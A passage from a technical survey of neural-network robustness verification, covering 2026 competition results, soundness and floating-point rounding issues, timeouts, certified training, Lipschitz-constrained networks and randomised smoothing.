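The main track gained several difficult benchmarks in 2026, including the transformers, so the slightly higher share of unanswered problems does not mean that the program got worse. The totals also depend heavily on safeNLP, an easy benchmark that supplied 1,080 of the 2026 problems. Without it, α,β-CROWN settled 91 percent of the problems.

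The results for individual benchmarks in 2026 varied much more.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
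| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the verification problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer benchmark, by contrast, keeps only the harder cases, leaving out images that a simple linear bound can verify or a strong attack can break.

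Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

### Wrong answers and rounding

Programs that implement exact verification methods sometimes give wrong answers, though the methods themselves should not. In 2026 NeuralSAT, which had come second the year before, gave 94 wrong answers, and nnenum gave 58. Agate, a new entry, gave 955. Its author attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. α,β-CROWN's only error was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

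These counts are probably too low, because for most problems nobody knows the correct answer. The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another program produces a valid counterexample. In 2026 a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, including the 77 on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time. ACT's extra proofs could be correct, but the organisers have no way to tell. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark also warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the images with known adversarial examples. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that others can check.

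Rounding causes a further problem. The theory treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of addition can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the margin is very close to zero, a proof about real numbers may not hold for the network as run, and the answer may differ between machines.

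In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of one millionth. The choice made a large difference for some programs. NNV's wrong answers rose from 0 to 19, all on CIFAR-100, and CORA's rose from 2 to 20.

A tolerance can also change the problem, because a property that holds exactly may fail once the constraints are loosened slightly. In 2026 a counterexample's input therefore had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers computed its output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the program still received its points, but the counterexample did not count against programs that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference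 software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline results reproducible but does not show which answer is true.

Verifiers also round when they compute their own bounds. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so its proofs depend on the rounding errors being smaller than the margin by which its bounds satisfy the property. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU.

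### Why a hard problem is often easy

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and even networks built like those in the hardness proofs can be easy to verify. One competition benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, as networks with one hidden layer. Trying every assignment could take 2^100 steps, yet four programs solved all 100 problems in 2026. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* also reports exact maxima from mixed-integer programming for 18 of its own constructions, which have 72 to 188 ReLUs.

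Small balls leave few neurons unstable. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on an MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1. When they bounded each ReLU's input over the ball, the solver explored 1.9 subproblems per image on average and did not need to branch for at least half the images. When they instead computed the bounds over all valid images, for the same network and question, the average rose to 650 subproblems and the solve time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

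This classifier was also easy to verify because it was trained to minimise a linear bound on the worst-case loss. Such training tends to make simple bounds accurate, as in the comparison by Salman and colleagues.

Many properties in the competition are also false, and a counterexample can end the search at once. In the triangle network with b = 0.35, a verifier that tries the image (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) does not need to branch. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, runs a gradient attack, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Branching therefore matters most for proofs, although the designers of some benchmarks widened the gap in proofs by removing problems that linear bounds solve immediately.

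The 3-SAT benchmark shows the same asymmetry. NNV and its successor n2v each found satisfying inputs for all 50 satisfiable formulas but did not prove unsatisfiability for any of the 50 unsatisfiable ones.

### What predicts a timeout

Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, using 10,000 test images per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 percent of the 60,000 runs timed out, but the rate differed widely between classifiers.

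| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

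At the smaller radii, the wide networks timed out about twice as often as the standard ones. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out is robust, its robust accuracy is 74.6 percent and the standard network's is 72.6 percent.

A larger radius did not lead to more timeouts. Each network had been trained for the radius in the table. Training for 8/255 greatly reduced the networks' accuracy, but it may have simplified them enough to make them easier to verify. More of the properties were also false at 8/255, where the verifier refuted robustness for about a fifth of the test images, compared with about a tenth at 2/255.

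The clearest evidence that unstable neurons cause difficulty comes from Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that makes verification problems harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes. For example, a ReLU whose input z lies between 1 and 3 is always on and outputs z. The expression 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) has the same value but contains two neurons that can switch. Since the function, the inputs and the correct answer stay the same, the extra difficulty can only come from how the network represents the function. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 78 percent of the problems in the Relusplitter benchmark, and in 2026 it settled all 120 problems in a new version.

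Other nonlinear operations also make bounds looser. Transformers, for example, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they use exponentials to weight them. A similar problem arises in proving that a system with a neural controller is stable, because the verifier must bound the network and the physical system together. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) report in *Hyperlyve* that branch and bound often requires too much computation for complex systems of this kind. Their program lists the network's linear pieces in parallel and checks each one separately, which works when the system has few state variables. It lists the pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and it proved stability for some systems that the leading verifiers had failed on.

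### Several GPUs

Extra GPUs can shorten the search by working on subproblems in parallel, or make room for larger networks. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, used four GPUs in its main experiments. But when the search tree doubles at every level, four times the computing power lets the search go only two levels deeper in the same time.

Memory is a separate constraint, because the usual software keeps all the weights and the matrices for the linear bounds on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways of dividing them between two GPUs. Dividing both the weights and the bound matrices cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 units. But the method falls back on interval arithmetic for some hidden layers, which made the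 bounds much looser in deeper networks. For a six-layer MNIST network, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by up to 792, so they were still valid but useless for certification.

Dividing only the weights and assembling each layer's matrix just before use left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. With this method, the verifier completed an exact proof for a residual network from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. The network has at most 3.8 million parameters and already fits on one GPU, so the proof shows that the method works with branch and bound but does not extend verification to larger networks. During the search, the slopes α for individual neurons used more memory than the weights, and this method does not divide them.

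### The distance to the largest models

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many. It takes up to 2,048 tokens, each represented as 12,288 numbers, for a total of about 25 million. Some open-weight models now have more than a trillion parameters, and some current models accept a million tokens.

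The competition's transformers are a closer comparison to language models, which have the same basic architecture. These transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN still failed on 77 of 200 problems in which each pixel could change by at most 1/255. GPT-3 has 96 layers and about two million times as many parameters.

In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks only a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, not Sentence-BERT itself. Each proof covers a box around the representations of a sentence and some of its paraphrases, and does not apply to paraphrases outside that box.

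## Can a guarantee be had without solving the hard problem?

Yes, because the hardness results concern verifiers that must handle every network. A designer who also chooses the network can train one for which a quick-to-compute bound is nearly exact, or build it from layers whose norms are easy to control. A third method, randomised smoothing, works with any network, but its guarantee applies to a vote over the network's outputs on noisy inputs, not to the network itself. These methods are consistent with the hardness theorems because each may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust.

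### Training against a bound

For a two-class classifier with margin m, training usually minimises the loss log(1 + e^{−m}), which is small when the margin is large. Robust training should use the worst-case margin in the ball, but that is hard to compute. Adversarial training uses the margin that an attack finds, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses a lower bound on the worst-case margin, so it minimises an upper bound on that loss.

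In the triangle network with b = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case margin is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.64. Interval arithmetic bounds the margin from below by 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which gives a loss of 1.10. Gradient descent can lower the loss of 1.10 by making the network more robust or by tightening the bound, and both help a verifier.

Interval bounds are loose when paths through the network cancel. Suppose an input reaches the output through two hidden units that stay on, and the weights along the two paths multiply to 3 and −2. The true slope of the output with respect to that input is 1, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and gets 5. If the products are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the true slope and the interval slope are both 1. Training against interval bounds therefore favours networks with little cancellation, which resemble the non-negative matrices whose norms are easier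 to compute.

It also favours units that are off throughout the ball. If a unit's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, its output ranges from 0 to 0.2. Lowering its bias by 0.2 switches it off, so it no longer widens the ranges in later layers. Smaller weights narrow all the ranges, so fewer of them contain zero. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, found that fewer units are active in certified networks. Exact verification is also faster when fewer units are unstable.

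Training with tighter relaxations usually produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues report that interval arithmetic, the least precise bound, still works best, and they cite earlier work to attribute this to the abrupt changes in the loss that tighter relaxations cause. But interval bounds alone restrict a network too much, so recent methods combine them with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss at an adversarial example. SABR computes intervals only over a small box around such an example. Neither loss is a valid upper bound, but it doesn't need to be, because an exact verifier checks the trained network.

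*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network while keeping the interval loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) retuned the older methods. The table compares some of these results with ordinary training of the same seven-layer architecture. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

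| Dataset and l_infinity radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 94.0% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 79.2% | 65.1% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 53.7% | 35.8% | AD-CERT |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 39.8% | 30.7% | MTL-IBP, retuned |

Progress at 8/255 has almost stopped. Plain interval training, a method from 2018, reaches a certified accuracy of 35.4 percent when Kaulen and colleagues tune it well. Published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their figures would be comparable, but got worse results when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate validation images.

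### Layers that cannot stretch

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a given network is hard, but a designer can fix the constant in advance. Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points, so the whole network never does either. For l_2 perturbations, the certified radius is then

margin / √2.

The √2 appears because the margin is a difference of two scores, and moving the score vector by a distance r can change that difference by up to √2·r. A margin of 0.5, which takes a single forward pass to compute, therefore certifies a radius of about 0.35.

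A large margin means little without a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) plots the margins of two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, so training has to enlarge them, for example by penalising any margin below √2·ε.

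Multiplying layer norms gave very loose bounds for ordinary networks because successive layers stretch different directions the most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve every vector's l_2 length, so they stretch no direction more than another. ReLUs would still shorten vectors, so many designs instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values within each pair and preserves length. Combining MaxMin with orthogonal layers makes the product bound tight, according to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025).

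One way to keep a matrix orthogonal during training is to write it as exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ can be any square matrix, so gradient descent can change θ freely. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has the rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates the orthogonal matrices directly. For small steps, it uses only the first few terms of the exponential series, and it corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. The largest LipNeXt model has two billion parameters.

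These designs use l_2 or l_infinity at every layer because the 2→2 and ∞→∞ norms are easy to compute. A design that used l_4 throughout would involve 4→4 norms, which are hard even to approximate.

However, a norm that is easy to compute is not enough for a good network. A designer can keep the ∞→∞ norm at 1 by rescaling rows, but a row such as (1/2, 1/2) still sends (1, −1) to 0. The only square matrices that preserve every l_infinity length are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs, and they leave far less to learn than rotations, which preserve l_2 length. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that standard Lipschitz networks have fundamental limits in l_infinity, both in certifying robustness and in approximating Lipschitz functions.

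Another kind of neuron avoids these limits. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum with a distance:

u(x) = ||x − w||_∞ + b.

Each neuron in an l_infinity distance net outputs u, the largest coordinate difference between its input x and its weights w, plus a bias b. If no coordinate of x changes by more than ε, the triangle inequality ensures that u changes by at most ε. With x = (0.5, 0.2), w = (0.1, 0.4) and b = 0, the output is 0.4, and changing each input by up to 0.1 keeps it between 0.3 and 0.5. The same bound holds through every layer, so one class's score can fall by at most ε while another's rises by at most ε. The network is therefore certifiably robust when half the margin between the top two scores exceeds ε. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) notes that large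 enough networks of this type can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in l_infinity on a bounded region.

SortNet, a generalisation of these networks, has a certified accuracy of 40.4 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, higher than every ReLU network they list. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is 56.9 percent, well below AD-CERT's.

A certificate is valid only if the constant is correct. Some programs estimate each layer's norm with the power method, which gives only a lower bound, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that other researchers found in the reference code for GloRo, a certified training method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.4 percent of MNIST test images at an l_2 radius of 1.58, even though the model had adversarial examples within that radius.

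### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier f and builds a new one, g. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to choose for x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g's prediction stays the same within the l_2 radius

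(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

This number comes from the case of a linear classifier. If f has a flat boundary and noisy copies of x stay on the correct side 90 percent of the time, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. Moving x that far towards the boundary makes the noisy copies split evenly between the two sides. No other f with the same probabilities can reach an even split with a smaller move, so the radius is valid for every f, including networks that are infeasible to verify exactly.

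The certificate applies only to g. The original network f may have adversarial examples very close to x, or even misclassify x itself, as long as it usually classifies noisy copies of x correctly.

The guarantee is also statistical, because a program has to estimate p_A by sampling. If f gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If the answers also all agree on 10,000 copies, the radius is 1.60, and on 100,000 it is 1.91. Hu and colleagues report that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, which is why most studies certify at most 1,000 images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 images.

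An ordinary network performs badly on very noisy images, so early versions required training f on them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes how a denoiser removes this need by cleaning each noisy copy before an existing classifier classifies it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and achieved a certified accuracy of 71 percent at an l_2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

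### The limit for l_infinity balls

An l_infinity ball of radius ε in d dimensions fits inside an l_2 ball of radius ε√d. Any l_2 certificate therefore also certifies an l_infinity ball with a radius √d times smaller. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 input values, √d is about 388. An l_2 radius of 1 then covers changes of only about 0.66/255 per value, and covering 8/255 requires an l_2 radius of about 12.

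Changing the type of noise does not remove this dependence on d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of distributions with independent noise in each coordinate, the largest certifiable l_p radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^{1/2−1/p} when p > 2. For l_infinity this rate is 1/√d, the same as for converted l_2 certificates. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) likewise finds Gaussian noise optimal in its dependence on d.

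*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any noise distribution, certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires noise whose standard deviation grows like √d in almost every pixel, where d is the number of values in the image. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 ones, so by this scaling they need seven times as much noise per pixel. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise drowns out the image when d is large enough.

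Unlike the hardness results, these theorems would hold even if P = NP. They apply to certificates that treat f as a black box, so a method that used f's weights could do better. In practice, smoothing still gets its best l_infinity results by converting l_2 certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

### Three guarantees compared

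| Method | Guarantee | Classifier it covers | Computation per image | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | certain, usually for l_infinity | the trained network | from one interval pass to 1,000 seconds of exact search | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 2/255: accuracy 79.2%, certified 65.1% |
| Lipschitz-constrained layers | certain, for the norm used in the design | the trained network | one forward pass | CIFAR-10, l_2 36/255: accuracy 92.7%, certified 81.7% |
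| Randomised smoothing | holds with a chosen confidence, for l_2 | the vote over noisy copies | thousands of forward passes or more | ImageNet, l_2 0.5: certified 71% |

The two CIFAR-10 results are for very different balls. If every input value can change at once, an l_2 radius of 36/255 covers changes of only 0.65/255 per value. A radius of 108/255 covers almost 2/255, and at that radius LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8 percent, about nine points below AD-CERT's.

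Exact verification after certified training can take a great deal of computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying the CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with SABR for a perturbation radius of 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours and left the set of best configurations unchanged.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

A common objection is that provably robust networks are too inaccurate to be useful, and the results at 8/255 support it. AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher classified 73.6 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 42.0 percent under a strong attack. The certified network scored 53.7 and 36.7 percent. Since it was also slightly weaker under attack, its 20-point loss of ordinary accuracy came from making it provable rather than from making it robust. However, the verifier proved the certified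 network robust on 35.8 percent of the images, whereas it proved the teacher robust on none of the first ten, with 1,000 seconds for each.

At small l_2 radii, the latest networks lose much less accuracy. LipNeXt's 92.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 91.3 percent of the ordinary network in the first table. The comparison favors LipNeXt, which has 512 million parameters and was trained on extra images from a diffusion model. Without those images, a version half the size reached 85.0 percent accuracy and 73.2 percent certified accuracy.

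More data and larger networks both improve certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about five points. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a network needs much more capacity to be both accurate and smooth, and LipNeXt's results fit this. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers had almost no effect.

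On the full ImageNet dataset, the largest LipNeXt has an accuracy of 57.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent at a radius of 36/255. The classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses has an accuracy of 88.6 percent before smoothing. That classifier is a transformer. Lipschitz designs cannot simply adopt this architecture because its attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities together and so have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Replacement layers with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
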